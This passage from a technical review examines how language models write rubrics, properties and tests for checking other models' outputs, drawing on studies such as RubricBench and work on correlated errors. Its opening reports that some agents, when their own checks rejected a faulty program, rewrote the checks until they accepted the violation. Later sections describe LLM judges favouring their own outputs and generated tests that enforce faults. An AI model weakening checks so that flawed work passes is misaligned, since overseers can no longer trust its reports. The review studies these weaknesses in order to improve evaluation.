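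When the agents' own checks rejected the program they were shown, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually decided that the checks were wrong, and often ended up with checks that accepted the violation. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually decided that the program was wrong. These two caught nearly as many violations as before, but many of their checks also rejected the correct program. This is a practical reason to generate properties before the tested model produces its output, when the generator has no output to copy details from. Contrastive checklists, which a model writes after reading candidate responses, may carry a similar risk.

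### Three ways to decide what is correct

The first two measurements also depend on correct labels. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, an audit from August, studied generated tests for programming-contest problems. They distinguish three standards for calling a test's expected output right:

- **Direct model oracle.** The model that writes the test supplies the expected output.
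- **Single-reference oracle.** The tester runs one program that the contest has accepted and uses its output. This removes the model's mistakes about outputs, but the input may still be one that the problem doesn't allow.
- **Multi-implementation audit.** The tester runs several accepted programs and keeps the test only if they all finish and agree.

The first standard did badly. It was tested on 114 problems with three accepted programs each, using only inputs on which all three programs agreed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's expected output matched the programs' output 28% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B's matched it 50% of the time. Both models are small, and larger ones would presumably do better.

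The second standard has a weakness that is easier to overlook. A test can get credit for catching a faulty program even when it has nothing to do with the fault. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest prime factor of a number that is at least 2, and a test uses the number 1. The accepted program happens to return 1. Another submission has a real bug with large numbers, but it also crashes on 1, which is allowed because 1 is not a valid input. The test gets credit for that crash, although it never triggers the bug.

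Liang and colleagues measured the effect by adding altered copies of the test inputs and choosing the tests that caught the most faulty programs. Under the single-reference standard, the chosen tests seemed to catch 11.6 percentage points more faulty programs than Qwen2.5-Coder's original tests. After they removed the tests on which accepted programs disagreed, the gain fell to 2.1 points. Across two models and two sets of problems, using a single reference inflated the gain by 9.5 to 14.9 points.

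Accepted programs can disagree even when a test is good. Two doctoral students examined 300 of the inputs that the audit had rejected, and from their judgments Liang and colleagues estimate that 94.4% were invalid but 3.6% were valid. Accepted programs can also share a bug, so their agreement doesn't prove that a test is good. CodeSpecBench avoids much of the problem with invalid inputs because the online judge rejects them.

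### RubricBench

Plain-language properties usually have no online judge to supply correct outputs, so researchers tend to use the other two measurements. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used both in *RubricBench*. They took 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets that record which response people preferred. The requests cover general chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety.

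For each request, expert annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes/no questions (usually 4 to 6). They worked from the request alone so that the responses couldn't influence them. Two annotators wrote separate versions, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. The rubrics include requirements that the request implies but doesn't state, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

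With everything else held fixed, a model then had to pick the better response in each pair using no rubric, a rubric it had generated itself, or the human one.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
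| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. Writing their own rubrics improved the judges' scores by 2 to 7 percentage points, except for DeepSeek-v3.2, which improved by 19. Replacing those rubrics with the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points. Gemini-3-Pro was the best judge both without a rubric and with its own, but the human rubric helped it almost as much as it helped the weaker models.

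Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria directly, using a model to match human criteria with those generated by five rubric methods. The methods recovered between 26% (TICK) and 54% (CheckEval) of the human criteria. CheckEval may have done best because it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

More computation didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics didn't help either. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with up to eight.

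These figures don't show whether the models failed to generate the right criteria or generated them but failed to identify which mattered. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), which infers criteria for legal tasks from the instructions and source documents, argues that ranking candidate criteria is the bottleneck. If this also holds for RubricBench, sampling more rubrics would add useful criteria along with many distracting ones, and accuracy might well not improve.

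### Two reversed verdicts

One request in RubricBench is for Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries. The user wants the code to "handle all the cases", which no program of reasonable size can do. The human rubric therefore requires the response to acknowledge this, state which queries it supports and implement those. The generated rubric instead requires the code to handle all the cases. It also requires a particular code library and programming pattern that the user didn't mention.

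Response A is a partial converter presented as complete, while response B supports a subset and explains why handling everything is impossible. People preferred B, but the judge with the generated rubric preferred A.

The rubric's demand for a particular library is invalid because correct code can do without it. The criterion that the code must handle all cases should have failed response A too, since A handles only some of them. The judge seems to have accepted A's claim, which is an error in the checker rather than the rubric.

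The other request, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", doesn't include an interest rate. If 120,000 is a single deposit, it grows to about 291,000 in 30 years at 3% a year and to about 519,000 at 5%. If 120,000 is saved each year, the total is 3.6 million before interest. The human rubric checks whether the response points out the missing information, avoids calculating from guesses and asks the user for the rate. The generated rubric checks whether the arithmetic is right for whatever rate the response assumes.

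Response A asks for the rate, and response B assumes it is 3% and calculates an answer. Following the generated rubric, the judge rejected A for giving no number and accepted B. Under that rubric, an answer that assumed 5% would presumably have passed too.

In both cases, the generator wrote properties as if a correct response always does what the request literally says. A generator that does this writes invalid properties whenever the right response is to decline or question the request. The scores on safety requests fit this explanation. With Gemini-3-Flash as generator and judge, accuracy on them was 25.3% with generated rubrics and 91.3% with human ones, because the generated rubrics tended to require content that the response should have refused to give. The gap was smallest for instruction following (74.2% and 85.5%), where users state most of their requirements. But safety requests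 make up only 7% of the pairs, so they account for less than 5 points of the 27-point overall gap between the two kinds of rubric.

The human rubrics can also be disputed. For example, a response could ask for the interest rate and add that at 3% the total would be about 291,000. Many users would find that more helpful than a question alone, but it would fail the criterion against calculating from guesses.

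### What RubricBench's gap measures

Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs to mislead judges, which explains how a judge without a rubric can do worse than guessing. They kept a pair only if the request was complex, the worse response looked better, or the reasoning contained mistakes that the final answer didn't reveal. A response could look better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident.

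The accuracies are therefore weak evidence about ordinary requests. Models using TICK's checklists picked the preferred response in 45% to 50% of RubricBench's pairs, depending on the model, but in 75 of 100 RewardBench pairs when Zhou and Tan tested the checklists with newer models. Human rubrics may also have a smaller advantage outside RubricBench. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments with training on medical questions, physicians' rubrics did only slightly better than rubrics generated from the questions alone.

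Generated rubrics can also lower accuracy on other difficult pairs. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which simple generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. In each JudgeBench pair, one response is objectively correct.

The matching results need even more caution. Zhang and colleagues call the share of generated criteria that match no human one the "hallucination rate", and it ranged from 54% to 76%. But an unmatched criterion may be perfectly valid. Under their rule, two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. Take the request for the primes between 90 and 110 in descending order, and suppose the two rubrics are:

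- **Human:** contains every prime in the range and no other number; descending.
- **Generated:** all prime; all in range; none omitted; descending.

Only "descending" has a match, so the generator recovers half of the human criteria and has a hallucination rate of 75%. Yet both rubrics accept only the one correct answer. RubricBench's annotators had to put a single constraint in each criterion, which should make this problem less common.

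The length of the lists also affects the hallucination rate. Three of the five methods wrote 13 to 15 criteria on average. If a list of 15 contained an exact match for each of five human criteria, plus ten other valid ones, its hallucination rate would still be 67%.

Another of the paper's measurements suggests that most unmatched criteria are at least relevant. Claude 4.5 Haiku rated how necessary each criterion was for its request, and gave the lowest rating, meaning irrelevant or invented, to 17.9% of the generated criteria in a sample and 10.1% of the human ones. The matching is also uncertain, because a person and the matching model agreed on only 79% of 200 criteria. If about 70% of those had no match, a model that always answered "no match" would have agreed with the person about 70% of the time.

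Comparing rankings avoids matching criteria one by one. *GenRubric* (2026) measures how closely a generated rubric's ranking of a set of responses matches that of an expert's rubric. In one comparison, the rank correlation was 0.53 for GPT-5.2, the highest of seven general-purpose models, and 0.34 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The two primes rubrics would do well on this measurement because both put the correct answer first. But the result depends on which responses the tester chooses and which model applies the rubrics.

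Checkers also caused some of the errors on RubricBench. Even with human rubrics, the judges were wrong on 15% to 27% of pairs. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that response B lacked it but still chose B for its better explanation. In another, both responses failed an essential requirement, and the judge picked the one that satisfied four of the five criteria, much as a weighted score would.

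To separate the effect of the rubric from that of the judge, Zhang and colleagues had two people judge 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric. They were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics generated by Gemini. As the judge on the same pairs, Gemini scored 83% and 54%. The sample is small, but the same people did so much worse with the generated rubrics that the criteria seem to account for most of the difference on these pairs. The 8% that people got wrong with human rubrics may include mislabelled or ambiguous pairs, so 100% may not be attainable.

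Another method is to keep the checker fixed and change only the generator, as *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) does with GPT-4.1-mini as the checker. On JudgeBench, the final accuracy was 86.2% when GLM-5.1 wrote the rubrics and 64.0% when GPT-4.1 did. On a set of difficult chat questions, the four generators tested scored within 3 points of one another. The gap is probably larger on JudgeBench because its questions have definite answers, so a strong generator can solve the problem and put its solution in the rubric. In that case, the score partly measures how well the generator answers questions.

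### Rubrics from different models

A rubric that works with one judge may work less well with another. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) studied this in *Learning to Judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote criteria for four datasets of conversations, summaries and assistant responses, then used those criteria to score the texts. Each rubric covers a whole dataset rather than a single input, but how models interpret criteria matters for input-specific properties too.

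Siro and colleagues found that models apply their own rubrics fairly consistently, but that agreement between models is limited. GPT-4o's rubrics carried over to other models better than those of open-weight models such as Llama. Siro and colleagues measured consistency within a model by comparing its scores with and without examples in the prompt. This consistency varied a lot. GPT-4o's scores agreed 85% of the time on assistant responses, but GPT-4o-mini's agreed only 41% of the time on biomedical summaries.

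The models' criteria often had the same names as human ones. Without examples, between 33% and 100% of a model's distinct criteria matched a human criterion, depending on the model and dataset. In RubricBench, the range was 24% to 46%. Broad qualities such as "coherence" are much easier to match than specific requirements. Even when the names matched, the scores could differ. Models' coherence scores agreed closely with people's on conversations but much less on summaries, where coherence depends on the structure of the whole text.

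Models agreed with people least on factual content. When models applied criteria written by people, their scores correlated with people's scores at about 0.8 to 0.9 on conversations and assistant responses, about 0.5 on news summaries and below 0.3 on biomedical summaries. No generator was involved in writing these criteria, so a better one wouldn't fix this.

Chen, Han and colleagues conclude from GER-Eval that generating a rubric once and applying it with every model is methodologically flawed. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from five older models and from rubrics for whole datasets. But the evidence is a reason to measure a generator together with the checker that will apply its rubrics, and to measure again when either changes.

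## Errors shared by the generator and the tested model

A generator can score well on every measurement in the previous section and still produce properties that catch none of a particular model's errors. Those measurements average over many requests, but the properties can only catch errors on the requests that the tested model gets wrong, and the generator may make the same mistakes on those requests.

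Suppose a user drives to a town at 60 km/h, returns along the same road at 40 km/h, and asks for the average speed of the round trip. The correct answer is 48 km/h, because the slower leg takes longer, but 50 is a tempting mistake. If the tested model answers 50 and the generator writes the property "the answer is halfway between the two speeds", the wrong answer passes, and the correct answer would have failed.

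### How many errors get through

Suppose the tested model misreads 10% of requests and the generator shares 60% of those misreadings. Then

$$0.10 \times 0.60 = 0.06$$

so 6% of all requests end in a wrong answer that passes, and the check can catch at most the other 4%. If the generator shares every misreading, it catches none.

The table compares three generators on 1,000 requests, of which the tested model misreads 100. It assumes that a generator writes valid and sufficient properties whenever it reads the request correctly, and that when both models misread a request, they do so in the same way.

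| Generator | Requests it misreads | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares 60 of the 100 misreadings and makes no others | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Misreads 10% of requests, independently of the tested model | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Misreads the same 100 requests | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The independent generator catches more than twice as many errors as the generator in the top row, even though it interprets only 90% of requests correctly, compared with 94%. It also rejects 90 correct answers, so half of its rejections are false alarms. The generator in the bottom row accepts every answer, which a user could easily mistake for a sign that the answers are all correct.

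Published measurements often omit the share of the tested model's errors that the generator repeats, which this calculation needs. Many studies instead measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. By that measure, all three generators in the table score 100%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of matching wrong answers by the number of cases in which at least one model is wrong. By this more informative measure, the three generators would score 60%, 5% and 100%.

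### Common training data and habits

Different models often make the same mistakes, presumably in part because developers train them on much of the same text in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

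Some of this agreement doesn't require common training, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, as 50 is in the speed example, and two unrelated models might both choose it. Such agreement weakens a check just as much. But if the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will sometimes agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong, and the figures will then overstate how many errors the models share.

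Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. If $c$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_0$ is the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, the similarity is

$$\frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

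Two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 95%, their similarity is about 0.7. The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and similarity still rose with accuracy, but they did not establish why.

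Those models are now old, but a recent benchmark shows the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The generator has the most in common with the tested model when they are the same model. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measures how often ten models agree with themselves across 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule. In one of the paper's 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then answers the rewritten question. The model agrees with itself if it picks "none of the above", so the test needs no answer key.

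The researchers also measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more tended to repeat more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. A model's approval of its own answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, and a model that approves its own answers more consistently isn't necessarily safer.

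Ten models are too few to be confident about the trend, and it held only between models: within a single model, self-agreement on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. A large part of the association also came from one test of whether a model endorses its own answer when the reasoning behind it is incomplete. That resembles a common mistake in the medical data, where a model gives roughly the right advice but leaves out a warning or a follow-up step.

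Multiple-choice results probably overstate the problem for executable properties. Two models may both wrongly classify 91 as prime, but a primality routine will still reject that answer. The check misses the error only if the generator's mistake affects the property, as in the speed example.

### Tests that inherit faults

A generator that is given the output may write properties that match what the output does instead of what the request requires. Suppose a user requests a function that returns the median of a list, and the model's program returns the lower of the two middle numbers when the list has an even length. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 2, but the median is 2.5. A generator given this program may write the test `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2`, which the faulty program passes and a correct one fails.

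Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected faulty programs that models had written for three sets of Python tasks, then had the models write tests. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution. Tests that a model wrote from the task description in a fresh session detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the conversation already contained the faulty program.

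Including the program with the task description in a fresh session also lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Tests written from the program alone did only about 2 points worse than tests written from both.

The tests from the description detected more faults than the other tests, even though they weren't more numerous, didn't consistently run more of the code, and often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. This suggests that a generator that sees the program often picks an input that exposes the fault, then records the program's wrong result as the expected one. Konstantinou and colleagues think this is likely but did not check the expected results directly.

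Even a 25% detection rate misses most of the faults. The rate is low partly because the researchers excluded faults that more than half of the benchmark's own tests exposed, and chose the hardest remaining faulty program for each task.

Tests that inherit a fault can stay in a project for a long time, because developers keep tests and rerun them after each change to see whether anything has broken (regression testing). In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) cite the fall from 25% to 14%. They inserted artificial faults into 145 past changes to three large Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the faulty code.

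Depending on the library, between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The rest passed on both versions or failed on both. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a condition so that an ordinary call caused an error, and the generated test required that error.

Charoosaei and colleagues followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the libraries, and 83% to 91% still accepted the fault at the end. When a developer fixes such a fault, the test raises a false alarm about the corrected code.

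The testing procedure accounts for part of the imbalance between enforcing and revealing tests. As in existing tools, the model had to revise any test that failed on the code it saw, for up to six rounds. But a test that passes on the faulty code can't reveal the fault. All the revealing tests still failed after the last round, and existing tools would have discarded them.

### Checkers that favour their own family

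A wrong answer can also pass a correct property because the checker judges it too leniently. This isn't strictly a shared error, since the generator made no mistake, but the effect on the user is the same.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge their own and each other's outputs, one rubric item at a time. For IFEval and LiveCodeBench, code can determine whether an output satisfies an item, so the researchers could count how often a judge passed an item that the output had failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own outputs by its rate for outputs from unrelated models. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 3% of unrelated models' failures and 6% of its own has a ratio of 2. These are the ratios for the largest judge from each family:

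| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The size of the bias varies a lot, and some judges were harder on their own outputs than on others'. On IFEval, only two of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, given the statistical uncertainty. The HealthBench ratios are less reliable because the researchers used a majority vote of five models as the truth, since no code can check a physician's criteria.

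GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is large partly because the denominator is small. GPT-5 judged 97% of the items correctly, so it seldom passed other models' failures. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to notice. When Pombal and colleagues grouped outputs by how hard they were to judge, the ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. In the easiest group it was 0.

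GPT-5 may also be repeating its own mistakes. To decide whether a program passes a test, it has to work out how the program should behave, and it may get this wrong in the same way as when it wrote the program. Goel and colleagues found signs of this in judges that had no answer key, which gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

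Whether a judge recognizes its own outputs also seems to matter. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't. However, the outputs it recognized could also be the ones that contain its most typical mistakes.

More reasoning didn't reduce the bias. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of items correctly by default and 92% with a reasoning level set, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. Executable properties avoid the problem at the checking stage, because running a test gives the same result whoever wrote the program. Consistent with this, Holloway and colleagues found that X-PBT's failure rates stayed about the same when different models wrote the properties.

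### Hiding the output from the generator

Hiding the program from the generator is the remedy with the best evidence. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments, all five models detected more faults when they couldn't see the faulty program, and every difference was statistically significant. When the generator saw the program, detection was 13 to 16 points lower on average than with the task description alone, even if the generator first summarized the program, reasoned step by step or checked its own tests. Even deliberately vague descriptions alone led to better detection than the original description plus the program, by 11 to 14 points on one set of tasks.

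The five models are mostly small, but stronger ones can have the same weakness. In SpecGuardBench, showing Claude Opus 5 the violating program halved the share of violations its checks caught.

Hiding the output from the generator doesn't help when both models make the same mistake from the request alone. In the speed example, the generator could write a property that accepts the answer 50 without seeing that answer. Hiding the output also can't stop a checker from favouring its own model family, because the checker has to read the output. A tester can conceal which model wrote a response, but the checker may still recognize the style.

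### Using a different model family

Using a generator from a different model family than the tested model removes only some of their shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, when two models were both wrong, those from the same company chose the same wrong option about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on HELM. On the Hugging Face questions, the difference was about 7 points, and a common architecture added another 8. Changing companies would therefore lower the rate of matching wrong answers on HELM only from about 62% to 60%. A generator from a different family might also be right more often where the tested model is wrong, but these figures don't measure that benefit because they cover only cases where both models are wrong.

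A group of judges from different families can reduce self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a majority vote of the five judges in the table above, the ratio for GPT-5's outputs on LiveCodeBench fell from about 20 to 4. On IFEval, the vote made no clear difference for any of the five. The judges also wrongly passed some of the same items. Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to including accurate judges, and less to mixing families. But their regression predicts individual judges' ratios, not the ratio after voting, so it doesn't really test that explanation.

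A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, so in about five out of six cases where the best model was wrong, another model was right. A tester could catch these errors by flagging any answer that differs from another model's, but with 14 other models, this would also flag many correct answers.

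If mistakes keep becoming more similar as models improve, using a generator from a different model family will help even less. It would be better to choose a generator by how many of the tested model's errors it repeats than by who developed it. Counting those errors requires a sample of requests with known answers.

### Giving the generator information that the tested model lacked

Two models that see the same ambiguous request may misread it in the same way, even if different companies built them. Extra information can settle the meaning. For "remove duplicates", an example from the user such as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] → [1, 2, 3, 4] rules out the reading that removes all copies of any repeated number. If such information corrected half of the shared misreadings in the earlier calculation, wrong answers that pass would fall from 6% to 3% of requests.

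The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. Reference answers improved the rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and human criteria greatly improved verdicts on RubricBench, but a user with a new request usually has neither. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that tests written from a correct program detected fewer bugs when the generator didn't also have the task description, but this setup also requires a correct program. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend taking expected results from specifications or from developers' descriptions of their changes, but did not test this.

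The generator needs reliable information that didn't come from the tested model. Extra information doesn't always help, since giving the generator a faulty program made the tests worse.

The tested model should often get the same information as the generator, because it would then make fewer mistakes. But any error in that information could mislead both models, and some information arrives only after the tested model has answered. In the speed example, the user might later find that the car recorded 120 km in 2.5 hours. The generator can then write the property "the speed times 2.5 equals 120", which accepts 48 and rejects 50, even if the generator would have answered 50.

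## Testing and repairing properties before they are used

A second model can review properties to catch invalid ones before they reject correct answers. But the reviewer can also be wrong, and so can a third model that checks the reviewer. Suppose a generator writes 100 invalid properties, and each reviewer catches half of the invalid properties it sees. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, one reviewer would leave 50, two would leave 25 and five would leave about 3. But if 40 of the 100 come from a misreading that all the models share, at least 40 will remain no matter how many models review them.

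So the chain has to end in something other than another model's opinion. The table shows how the seven sources of authority in Mughal and Bilal's review of 83 studies apply to their example, a function that should report that 1900 was not a leap year.

| Source of authority | What one could point to | Studies that mainly rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | The rule that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400 | 35 |
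| Current program or its tests | What the function returns for 1900 now | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Nothing outside the model | 17 |
| A person | Criteria that somebody supplied for this judgment | 7 |
| Another implementation | What a separate calendar program returns | 5 |
| An earlier version | What the function returned before the last change | 2 |
| Crashes and malformed output | The function crashed | 0 |

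Any of these sources can be wrong, and Mughal and Bilal note that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested implementation. Researchers planted faults to see whether the oracle caught them in only 13 of the 83 studies. For a few tasks, the checking can end in a proof, as it does for program checkers, but for most requests only weaker evidence is available.

### Known cases

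The simplest way to test a property is to run it on a case whose correct verdict is known. Property-Generated Solver does this when it discards properties that reject a public example. In *PropGen*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2026) go further and repair the property.

PropGen tests Android apps, which seldom come with a written specification. It explores an app by using it, and records what happens when it completes a task such as attaching a photo to a note. GPT-5.2 then turns the recording into a property with three parts: when the property applies, what steps to take, and what the screen should show afterwards. Another program uses the app at random and checks the property whenever it applies. (When the researchers instead gave the model only each app's official description, none of the 240 properties it wrote was valid, because they referred to buttons and functions that didn't exist.)

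The property generated for adding a photo to a note required the app to return to a page labelled "Notes" and show a thumbnail. This raised false alarms because the app returns to the "Archive" page if the user opened the note from there, and shows a small icon instead of a thumbnail in its compact view. PropGen compared the original recording with a run that caused a false alarm, and relaxed the last part of the property to allow either page and either kind of picture. The repaired property then exposed a real bug in which the photo never appears in the note if the user opens the audio recorder before taking the photo.

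Across 12 apps, the researchers confirmed by hand that 127 properties raised false alarms. Reading the properties hadn't been enough to find these problems. Two graduate students had read all 985 property descriptions and judged 912 faithful to what the app does. Even if all 73 they rejected were among the 127, at least 54 of the 127 had passed this review. Some of those may have gone wrong later, when the model translated the description into code.

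PropGen repaired 118 of the 127 properties. It changed the condition for applying the property in 53 cases, what the screen should show in 64, and the steps in one. In five of the nine failures, it changed the wrong part of the property. In the other four, the new version no longer tested what the original was meant to test.

These failures show why two known cases aren't enough to determine what a property should be. A repaired property still had to hold on the original recording and had to stop raising the false alarm, but a property that accepts everything would pass both of these automatic checks. If PropGen had dropped the requirement that the photo appear, the false alarms would have stopped, but the property would also have missed the audio recorder bug. Xiong and colleagues therefore counted a repair as successful only if people confirmed that it kept the property's original purpose.

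People also decided which violations were false alarms. If somebody mistakes a bug for normal behaviour, the repair will make a valid property accept the bug. A bug already in the app can also enter a property through the recording. Xiong and colleagues consider this risk limited because PropGen uses only tasks that it completed and describes them in general terms. However, an app can complete a task and still show a wrong result. The properties did find 25 new bugs, five of which the developers have fixed.

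### Clauses of a written specification

If each test comes from a particular clause of a written specification, a reviewer can compare the test with the clause. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how much deriving tests this way helps. A model wrote a small function from a short request, such as a request to keep a number between a lower and an upper limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote four or five tests for the function without seeing its code.

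In the grounded version, the tester also received a list of rules and wrote one test for each. One rule for the example requires the function to report an error if the lower limit is above the upper one. In the main comparison, the tester received only the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases, and wrote the same number of tests. A separate set of tests, which no model saw, found bugs in 30 of 48 programs. The table shows how many of those 30 each kind of tester caught.

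| What the tester received | Caught, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Request only | 0 |
| Request, with instructions to list the required behaviours first | 2 |
| Request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| Request, with instructions to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| Request, with instructions to write general properties for random inputs | 28 |
| Request and the rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| Request and the rules as a list, one test per rule | 30 |

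Most of the benefit came from the content of the rules, since the paragraph worked almost as well as the list. Writing more tests or planning them first made little difference.

Grounded tests also raised fewer false alarms. On three other tasks, the tester without rules rejected correct programs in 33% of checks, while the grounded tester rejected none. One task was to convert a positive whole number to a spreadsheet column's letters. The tester without rules required an error for 0, but the reference program returns empty text. Similarly, two of 15 sets of general properties rejected the reference program for reading Roman numerals because they required an error for "IIII", which no rule forbade.

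Planting faults in correct programs doesn't expose tests that expect the wrong output. When Haeri and Ghelichi planted faults, the tests without rules caught 141 of 147 altered programs and the grounded tests caught 138. For a function that writes durations as text, the tests without rules expected "1h 0m 0s", but the specification required "1h". They therefore rejected the correct program as well as altered ones, which partly explains their higher count.

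The 30 faulty programs were attempts at only five tasks, six per task, so the comparison is much smaller than it appears. On a larger set of 18 tasks, including these five, the grounded version produced more correct programs after repair on nine and tied on the other nine. The gap also depends on the setup. Without the rules, the same tester caught all 30 faulty programs when Haeri and Ghelichi accessed it through a different service, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught only half.

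A more important limitation is that the requests didn't include the rules. The researchers chose requests that leave edge cases unstated and wrote the missing rules themselves, so the grounded tester had information that the programming model didn't. This supports the previous section's suggestion to give a generator extra information if the user has any.

Having a model work out the rules from the request gave only part of the benefit. Tests based on those rules raised no false alarms but caught only 47% of the bugs. When the prompt emphasized errors and edge cases, the tests caught every bug but raised false alarms on 33% of correct programs. One invented rule required the Roman numeral function to reject lower-case letters. On 24 HumanEval+ problems, whose descriptions are more complete, the rules gave no advantage. Tests based on them caught 13 of 22 faulty programs, and tests written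 without them caught 14.

Haeri and Ghelichi also tried damaging the specification. Without the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty programs, but the remaining tests were all correct. When they added a rule that endorsed the bug, the tests still caught all 30 because the correct rule was still on the list, but 15 of 87 tests were wrong. The contradictory tests could at least alert a reviewer to the problem.

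A test derived from a correct clause can also miss a violation. One clause required a size of at least 1, and its test used 0. The test passed because the program rejected 0, but the program accepted −1.

### Agreement between programs and tests

When no rules or known cases are available, a tester can look for agreement among a model's own outputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write many programs and many tests for the same task, and ran every program on every test. CodeT puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group. If a group has $n$ programs and they pass $m$ tests, its score is

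$$\text{score} = n \times m$$

CodeT then returns any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose the task is to square a number, and the model writes three programs and five tests, two of which are wrong:

| Test | `n * n` | `n ** 2` | `2 * n` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `f(0) == 0` | pass | pass | pass |
| `f(2) == 4` | pass | pass | pass |
| `f(3) == 9` | pass | pass | fail |
| `f(1) == 2` | fail | fail | pass |
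| `f(5) == 10` | fail | fail | pass |

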